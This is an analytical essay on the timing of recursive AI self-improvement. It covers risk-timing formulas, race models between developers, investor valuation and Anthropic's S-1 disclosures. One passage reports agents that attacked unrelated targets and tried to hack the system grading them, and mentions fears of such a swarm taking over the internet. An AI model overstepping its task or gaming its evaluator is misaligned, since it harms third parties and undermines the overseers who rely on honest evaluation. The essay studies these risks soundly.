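The same gap can arise with people who are risking their own lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Teaching such actors to make AI safer may therefore not always reduce the danger, since they might use the improvement to start sooner.

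Liability could narrow the gap by raising the company's L. Each doubling of 1 + L adds ln 2 years, or about eight months, to the wait. A company that would lose assets equal to the whole gain has L = 1 and waits 1.5 years. To make it wait 3.2 years, a court would have to be able to collect ten times the gain, which is more than the company would have. Liability also could not be enforced if the disaster killed everyone. A charge of 10p, paid when the company starts, would avoid both problems and give the company the same objective as society, but someone outside the company would have to estimate p.

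Even without rivals, managers may want to hurry so that they are still in charge when the project succeeds. A manager who has a 20% yearly chance of leaving, and who cares only about success during their tenure, has a k of roughly 0.3 instead of 0.1. With L = 0, any k above 0.25 means starting at once, despite the 20% risk. A rival that might succeed first would raise k in much the same way. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. This is a guess about one man's character, and Amodei has since called for a slower pace. But the worry also applies to other managers, because a fairly ordinary wish to see the project finished is enough to make starting at once the preferred choice.

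Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a regulator should deal with a firm that gives more weight than society does to society's gains, or less to its harms. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn. The regulator does not need to set a minimum speed, because if an overeager firm goes slower than the cap, it does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society. But to set the cap, the regulator has to solve society's own timing problem, which requires something like p(t).

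### How fast the risk falls

The example assumed that the risk falls by 63% a year. If it falls at a general rate s, so that p(t) = 0.2e^(−st), the best wait becomes

t = (1/s) × ln[0.2(1 + L)(k + s) ÷ k].

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait with L = 0 | Best wait with L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (s = 0.1) | none | 14.8 years |
| 39% (s = 0.5) | 0.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 63% (s = 1) | 0.8 years | 3.2 years |
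| 86% (s = 2) | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% (s = 5) | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |

The company's and society's preferred start dates differ most when safety research is slow. The company gains little by waiting, so it starts immediately, while society would wait almost 15 years. When safety research is very fast, the two dates are close together because the research is soon finished.

Some safety work may be impossible until stronger models exist to study. Suppose half of the original 20% risk comes from faults that do not appear in today's models, so that p(t) = 0.1 + 0.1e^(−t). Waiting then removes less risk, and the company's best wait drops from 0.8 years to about ten weeks. For a society with L = 10, starting is not worthwhile at any date, because the expected loss from the remaining 10% risk exceeds the expected gain (0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1). It would be sensible to build somewhat stronger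 models, then stop and study them, but this works only if the developer can build them without letting the full self-improvement loop run.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to everyone alive today. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could raise that average to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97%.

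Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, while people continue to die at 2.5% a year. His formula is the timing rule above, with L and k set by these assumptions. Compared with never launching, success adds 1,360 years of life and a disaster takes away the 40 that people already had. So L is 40 ÷ 1,360, or about 0.03, and k is 0.025. L is therefore almost the same in a model of the interests of all living people as it is for a company that can lose only the prize.

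With an initial risk of 20%, the best wait in this model is eight months if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 2.6 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is best. These results depend heavily on the other assumptions. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, but if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best.

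In a more detailed version, the pace of safety work depends on whether the system exists yet. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once it does, because researchers can then test it and use its abilities in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause for a system with a 20% risk is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If the system is five years away and the developer could speed up its arrival, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which the developer builds the system immediately and then pauses for the same 1.3 years.

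The advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it works only if the developer can pause at that point. Bostrom treats building and launching as separate steps, but internal deployment can start recursive self-improvement before any launch. A developer following this advice would therefore need to delay internal deployment for the full length of the pause.

The most important objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, but the omission largely determines the answer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, raising L from 0.03 to 10 lengthens the best wait from eight months to 23 years. A reader of the forum version reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In the same eight-month case, people willing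 to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations should wait 11 years, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

In the same discussion, Bostrom defended working out what one moral view implies, since that view could form part of a more plausible one. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a less convincing one of the surgery comparison, which the paper doesn't present as conditional on a particular moral view. A patient who chooses an operation consents to the risk and risks only their own life. Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

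### Jones on growth and existential risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction faster economic growth could justify. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% each year it runs, but with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is growth divided by risk (10% ÷ 1%). In the United States, a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption today, and this multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

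How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on a parameter γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. If γ = 1, the value grows with the logarithm of consumption, so going from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Society would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all.

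In Jones's second model, society faces a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the benefit a person can get from consumption has an upper limit. Longer lives make far more difference, and they also drive Bostrom's results. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine that extends life, and much less on wealth.

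Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future people. If AI makes people richer but not longer-lived, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the same weighting can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too.

This second result is a poor reason to hurry. Jones compares using the AI now with never using it, and notes that he left out the option of delaying until the risk is lower. Someone who hardly discounts the future has a very small k, so they lose almost nothing by waiting some years compared with what they gain from a large cut in the risk. Later generations would get their longer lives either way. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, does allow pauses. In 2025 Houlden found an error in the code behind the published table of pauses, and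 in the corrected version pausing is best in some further cases.

### Does waiting make AI safer?

All of these arguments for waiting assume that the risk falls in the meantime, which time alone does not guarantee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or practise serious deception. He writes that trying to learn about dangerous AI from them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

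Amodei thinks current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. His main example of AI going wrong is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Researchers can now examine such behaviour directly instead of speculating about it. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk.

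This is a good answer to the objection that safety researchers have nothing to work on, but it could also justify pausing later. If researchers can learn so much more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, they may learn still more from the models of 2028, which is Bostrom's reason for pausing at the last moment. The best time to pause is probably when models are capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour but not yet to do irreparable harm. Amodei evidently thinks that time is now. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

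He doesn't estimate how much a year of research would improve safety. The economist Li Gan argues that proposals to slow AI depend on this unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe must stay below about 1% a month. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the developer's computing power, the research takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows a delay of up to 12 more, for a total of 30. The plan is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30).

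Gan also finds a way to wait at little loss to customers. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, after a year's wait it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety work. In one version of the scenario, where safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

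Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan distinguishes the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of running existing ones. A pause stops only the first risk from growing, so a developer that pauses with a very capable model in daily use is still exposed to the second. The timing rule does not account for this risk. Bostrom adds that pausing too early makes people less willing to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, in which case AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ends.

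Even if the risk falls, a developer has to know when it has fallen far enough. In the original example, the best time to start is when the risk reaches 9.1% for the company and 0.8% for society, and no existing test can distinguish these two levels. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If the results were independent, a system with a 9.1% risk would pass ten such tests in a row almost 40% of the time. Small errors in the estimate can also greatly change when a company with L = 0 starts. It waits more than nine months if it thinks the risk today is 20%, but starts immediately if it thinks the risk is 9%. Its own staff are best placed to make that estimate, but many of them would gain from an early start.

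## How does competition change the choice?

A developer with rivals loses more by waiting, because a rival may succeed first. Suppose a rival reaches full recursive self-improvement at a constant yearly rate h, and its success leaves nothing for the developer. After t years, the prize is still available with probability e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the factor e^(−0.1t) from the timing rule gives e^(−(0.1 + h)t), so the rival adds h to k, the rate at which delay reduces the prize's expected value.

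If h is 0.4, the rival has a 33% chance of winning within a year, and k rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For a company with L = 0, the best wait is ln[0.2(1 + k) ÷ k]. With k = 0.1 this was ln 2.2, or about 0.8 years. With k = 0.5 it is ln 0.6, which is negative, so the company should start at once and accept a 20% risk of disaster instead of 9.1%. The wait falls to zero once k reaches 0.25, which takes only a much weaker rival, with a 14% chance of winning within a year.

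A developer that gives full weight to harm to others (L = 10) still waits 1.9 years when k = 0.5, compared with 3.2 years when it has no rival. But such a developer should also count the harm that the rival might do. Let R be the value to society of a win by the rival. The developer should then start when

p = (k − hR) ÷ [11(1 + k)].

If the rival would start with a 20% risk, R is 1 − 11 × 0.2 = −1.2, and the best wait falls to 1.2 years. If the rival would start with a 3% risk, R is 0.67 and the best wait is 2.7 years. A developer that believes its rival is reckless therefore waits less than half as long, so a developer that wants to start early has a motive to believe it. Even then, in this example, it starts at once only if it gives little weight to harm outside the company.

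### The race model

So far we have treated the rival as a fixed hazard, but real rivals react to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds the equilibrium of those reactions in a model where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

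Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, dropping precautions is the main way to win.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, which gives

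s = µ ÷ (en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. For two fully hostile teams with µ = 1, s is one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, since each would still win half the time and every win would succeed. But from that position either team could gain by cutting a few precautions, and the other would then have to follow.

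If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the follower 0.5. The follower scores 0.5 if it takes no precautions, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how much a team dislikes its rival. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and it values a 30% chance of its own success no more than a 60% chance that a rival it only half dislikes succeeds.

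The table gives the average risk of disaster under the model's formulas. With "private" knowledge, each team knows only its own capability.

| Setting | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

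The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not always. With private knowledge, e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and they rarely win against many others.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every row. When two teams know they are close, each can see that slightly less caution would decide the race. This complicates a joint slowdown, because rivals need to see some of each other's work to verify it. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Frontier developers have something between private and public knowledge, because they can test each other's released models but not the internal ones.

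The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e, and the teams in the model choose their safety level once, without bargaining or learning. The link between the size of a lead and the amount of safety it allows is more robust, because it depends only on precautions taking time and the follower wanting to win.

### Does a small lead grow?

The race model assumes that finishing first is very valuable, and recursive self-improvement might be a reason to think so. If AI software doubles in quality every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 1.19 times as good as the follower's. If quality improves 30-fold a year, the same lead makes the leader's software 2.3 times as good. The lead in months could also grow, because the leader does its research with a better AI.

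In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic, which he called "the current top lab", let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he argued that a company that does, and that has the best model, should prevent its own staff from using it for frontier research. A waiting period prevents such use for a few weeks at a time.

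Those who expect leads to grow often fear a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months could grow that large would see second place as total defeat, which corresponds to an e close to 1 in the race model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that leads will get that large. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) The advantage may depend on the distance between rivals. An AI at some future level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15, but not one whose AI is at level 29. Followers can also keep the gap small. Pushing the frontier forward gets harder, while catching up is cheaper, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leading model's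 answers. A state can also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 withstands a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A state that feared domination could also sabotage a rival's data centre or fire missiles at it.

None of this guarantees that followers keep up. A thief needs the chips and skill to run and improve a stolen model, and AI may help defenders as much as attackers. An intelligence explosion might also open a gap faster than anyone could copy the results. The paper responds that domination requires some person or group to control the leading AI, and that a very fast process makes it more likely that nobody does. It would be surprising if a company could stay ahead of every spy and imitator while its staff still had time to check what it was building.

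A better model also does not necessarily give a country power over others. The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks in *The Race to What?* how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI can't yet build weapons quickly, because robotics has advanced more slowly. A company has even less to gain from having the best model, since it competes for customers and staff, and the second-best model can sell very well.

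Shared progress can let self-improvement sustain itself across several companies even when it couldn't within any one of them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models developers who learn from each other's papers, software and former employees. Suppose that each improvement at one of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 times as much at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither company's progress can sustain itself alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. Across both companies, however, the total is 1.1, so their combined progress feeds on itself. A developer could therefore judge correctly that its own process was under control and still be part of an intelligence explosion. One company's withdrawal might also slow progress more than expected, because in this example the remaining company would fall back to 0.7. Nobody has measured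 these numbers for real companies.

### The argument over racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They write mainly about states. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assign, then revise one side's payoffs in three cumulative steps, shown in the table. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

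| Outcome for one side | Case for racing | Racing is riskier | Winning is worth less | Cooperation helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by racing, whether the other side holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if neither raced.

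The paper lowers the payoff when both race because racing increases several dangers. Solving alignment would address the danger of an AI seizing power, but not the dangers of a government misusing an obedient AI, a war to stop a rival from winning, or a gradual transfer of power to machines under competitive pressure. These problems need laws and agreements, which take time. Racing also weakens technical safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Testing also does little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test reveals a dangerous model.

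Doubts about a decisive advantage then reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Finally, safety agreements raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

The last step is more important than the paper suggests. Before it, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and racing is better if the other side races. A cautious government would therefore race, since racing could leave it better off but never worse off. With the final payoffs, holding back is better if 5q > 3q + (1 − q), where q is the chance that the other side also holds back. This means q must be above one third. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but the case against racing depends on mutual restraint being worth more than racing alone, and on some trust that the other side will hold back.

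Supporters of racing reply, with good reason, that if the rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one does. Joining in adds a little to it and greatly reduces the chance that the rival dominates. The final payoffs are consistent with this, since racing against a rival that races is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Anthropic makes a related case for staying ahead of China in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules, and that democracies already have a "substantial lead in compute".

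Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race, and they warn that racing may prompt the other side to start. They take no position on what to do if a rival were certain to race. In 2025 they could argue that no race was under way, since governments were investing little, researchers moved freely between laboratories, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

The argument that a developer can avoid provoking a race by staying out of it is weaker for companies in 2026, because it doesn't apply to a developer that already has fast rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

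A better answer to the reply questions the ranking of the two worst outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their payoffs. If two racers have a high enough chance of causing extinction, the payoff when both race falls below zero, and holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival that races. So the dispute depends heavily on how much a second racer adds to the risk. A second racer changes little if the rival alone would almost certainly cause a disaster, or almost certainly wouldn't. It matters most if the rival would be careful without competition.

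### Spending a lead on caution

A developer that is ahead can wait a while without losing first place. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Such estimates are rough because companies keep their best models private for a time.

The timing rule shows what these leads might be worth. Suppose no rival can catch up before the lead runs out, so k is 0.1 until then and 0.5 afterwards. A company with L = 0 waits until its lead is gone or the risk reaches 9.1%, whichever comes first.

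| Lead | Best wait | Risk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 15.6% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12.1% |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 9.1% |

An American company that considers only its nearest American rival can therefore wait about three months without falling behind. If the American companies coordinated, they could wait longer, because their lead over China is larger. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a coordinated slowdown would provide more time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

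The size of a company's lead also limits which levers it can use alone without falling behind. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay a company by 37 days, so even a company three months ahead would keep its lead. They estimate a 126-day delay for a 60-day period, which is probably longer than the gap between the leading American companies but only one to two thirds of the gap with China. It is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic has adopted only the shorter period on its own. The 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research would cause a delay of about a year, which would use up the entire lead over China.

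Extra time is useful only if the developer does something with it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Some are among its most senior capabilities researchers, so the transfer slows the model further.

Even the longer lead is short compared with what safety may require. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The group would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

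These comparisons assume that followers keep their speed when the leader slows down, which is too pessimistic if they depend on copying the leader. Suppose a follower is three months behind and moves at half its usual speed without new results to imitate. If the leader stops, the follower needs six months to catch up. A leader with more chips than its rivals might also regain a lead it lost by pausing. For both reasons, a pause would hurt the leader's position less than the size of its lead suggests, although relying on them would be a considerable risk.

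### Can one company's restraint move the others?

In a June 2026 article from the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing. It adds that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to stay ahead, but the arithmetic partly supports it. If a rival is three months behind and keeps its speed, a lone pause delays any given capability by at most three months.

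A pause by one company also leaves fewer teams in the race, which should reduce the risk more in a race between two than in a crowded one. In the race model with no knowledge, e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk falls from 80% to 75% when one of five teams withdraws. When one of two withdraws, it falls from 50% to zero, because the remaining team has no competitor. However, every team in the model has the same attitude to risk, so it cannot capture Anthropic's worry that the most careful team would be the one to leave.

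Amodei's main argument for restraint by a single company is the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and after a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

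This depends on his account of his own company's influence, and what the recruits say may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think doing so will help them get the job.

His larger objection is that a company that tries to lead draws others into two races at once, one for safer practices and one for superintelligence. Amodei admits this tension, writing that the strategy works better for the company in first place but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case against pausing alone, since a company that fell to second place would keep some of its influence.

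Two of Amodei's examples suggest that rivals are more likely to copy restraint when it does little harm to their business. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI's ChatGPT but held back because it was unsure whether it wanted to start a race. The decision had "real commercial consequences", and the race began anyway with another company in front. Anthropic was also the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a safety framework that requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous, and he said that the other companies followed within months. The policy required little of them at the time. They did not copy the delay, which would have lost them the market.

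Olle Häggström rejects the strategic calculation. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander criticized it in November 2026, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it. Stopping alone would gain a few months at most if rivals carried on, so most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness among governments, the public and other companies. A leading developer that gave up its position because it thought the work too dangerous would be far harder to dismiss than one that issued a warning and kept going.

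Rivals have responded to Amodei's calls, at least in words. Within a day of his September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also echoed the call for guardrails after Anthropic delayed its next model. Such statements are easy to make. If a rival delayed its own training by six weeks in response, that would be much better evidence for the race to the top.

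## How do investors value the power to start or wait?

A developer needs investors' money to keep competing, and investors have their own interest in when recursive self-improvement starts. They value a company by the profits they expect from it, discounted for time and risk. Recursive self-improvement could raise those profits, because better models sell for more and a company whose AI does the research can make them faster and with fewer people, but it could also destroy the company. An investor therefore has to guess whether going ahead would succeed and whether the company's leaders would go ahead.

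A share price reflects these guesses along with many others. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so buyers paid about 22 times annualized revenue. But revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and an investor could have justified the price by expecting a few more years of fast growth, without considering recursive self-improvement.

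### What the choice is worth

Suppose a company is worth 100 if it never starts full recursive self-improvement and simply keeps selling the kind of model it has. If it starts, it is worth 400 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise. A company that is bound to start is worth 0.6 × 400 = 240. If it can first run a perfectly reliable test, and starts only when the test shows that it will succeed, it is worth

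0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 100 = 280.

The freedom to stay out adds 40, because the company keeps its 100 in the 40% of cases where starting would have ruined it.

Now suppose the managers are too cautious and decline to start in half of the good cases. They start only 30% of the time, and the company is worth 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 100 = 190, or 50 less than if they had no choice. In general, if they decline in a fraction d of the good cases, the company is worth 280 − 180d. Their discretion adds value only if d is below 22%.

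Managers who ignore every warning reduce the value to 240, a loss of 40, while managers who never start lose 180. An investor who cares only about returns should therefore worry far more about a timid manager than a reckless one. This changes if we count harm to people outside the company. If a failed start also does them 1,000 worth of harm, a company that always starts has an expected value to society of 240 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −160. The test is then worth 440 to society but still only 40 to shareholders.

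The difference grows with the payoff. If success is worth 4,000 instead of 400, the test still adds only 40, because the company still saves 100 in 40% of cases, but declining half of the good cases costs 1,170 instead of 90. So the more investors expect from self-improvement, the less they gain, in proportion, from a company's ability to refuse it.

The test also has to be accurate. If it is right 80% of the time, there is still a 27% chance that starting would succeed after a warning. Starting is worth 109 in that case and staying out is worth 100, so shareholders would want the company to ignore the warning, and the test is worth nothing to them. It becomes useful at about 82% accuracy, and at 90% it adds 18 in value. No existing safety test for advanced AI has a known accuracy at predicting whether starting would succeed.

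Rivals reduce the value of waiting further. If they go ahead, a company that stays out may be worth only 20.

| How the company decides | Worth 100 if it stays out | Worth 20 if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| It never starts | 100 | 20 |
| It always starts | 240 | 240 |
| It follows a perfect test | 280 | 248 |
| It follows the test but declines half of the good cases | 190 | 134 |

In the right-hand column, discretion is worth at most 8, and the company loses more than that if managers wrongly decline just 4% of the good cases. Under strong competition, shareholders should therefore pay almost nothing for a company's power to wait, and may well pay to remove it.

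### What Anthropic tells its investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. The risk factors fill more than 90 pages, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

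Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that had to pay for such harm would charge the company for the risk in advance, which would give shareholders a reason to care about it. Without such an insurer, most of the harm beyond the company's value falls on other people, as in the example.

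In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. That would put Anthropic in the right-hand column of the table. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like a normal business.

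IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it does not plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a change to its safety framework to reflect this. The company can revise this plan, but shareholders who hoped for a fully automated laboratory have fair warning that managers might decline to build one.

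The passages on acceleration changed as the sale approached. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares these versions with the November 10 amendment, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not say which models, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

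Eight days before Anthropic set its share price, investors learned that the company expected the pace of its progress to double with substantial help from AI, but they got no date to use in a valuation. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. This secrecy may protect shareholders' profits, but it leaves shareholders guessing at the main factor behind them.

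Shareholders also have little say in how the company uses its discretion, since the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its public benefit purpose. Anyone who bought at $83 therefore accepted managers who might put other goals ahead of profit. If buyers understood this, the price already includes a discount for the waiting they expect, so waiting should move the price only if the company waits more or less than that.

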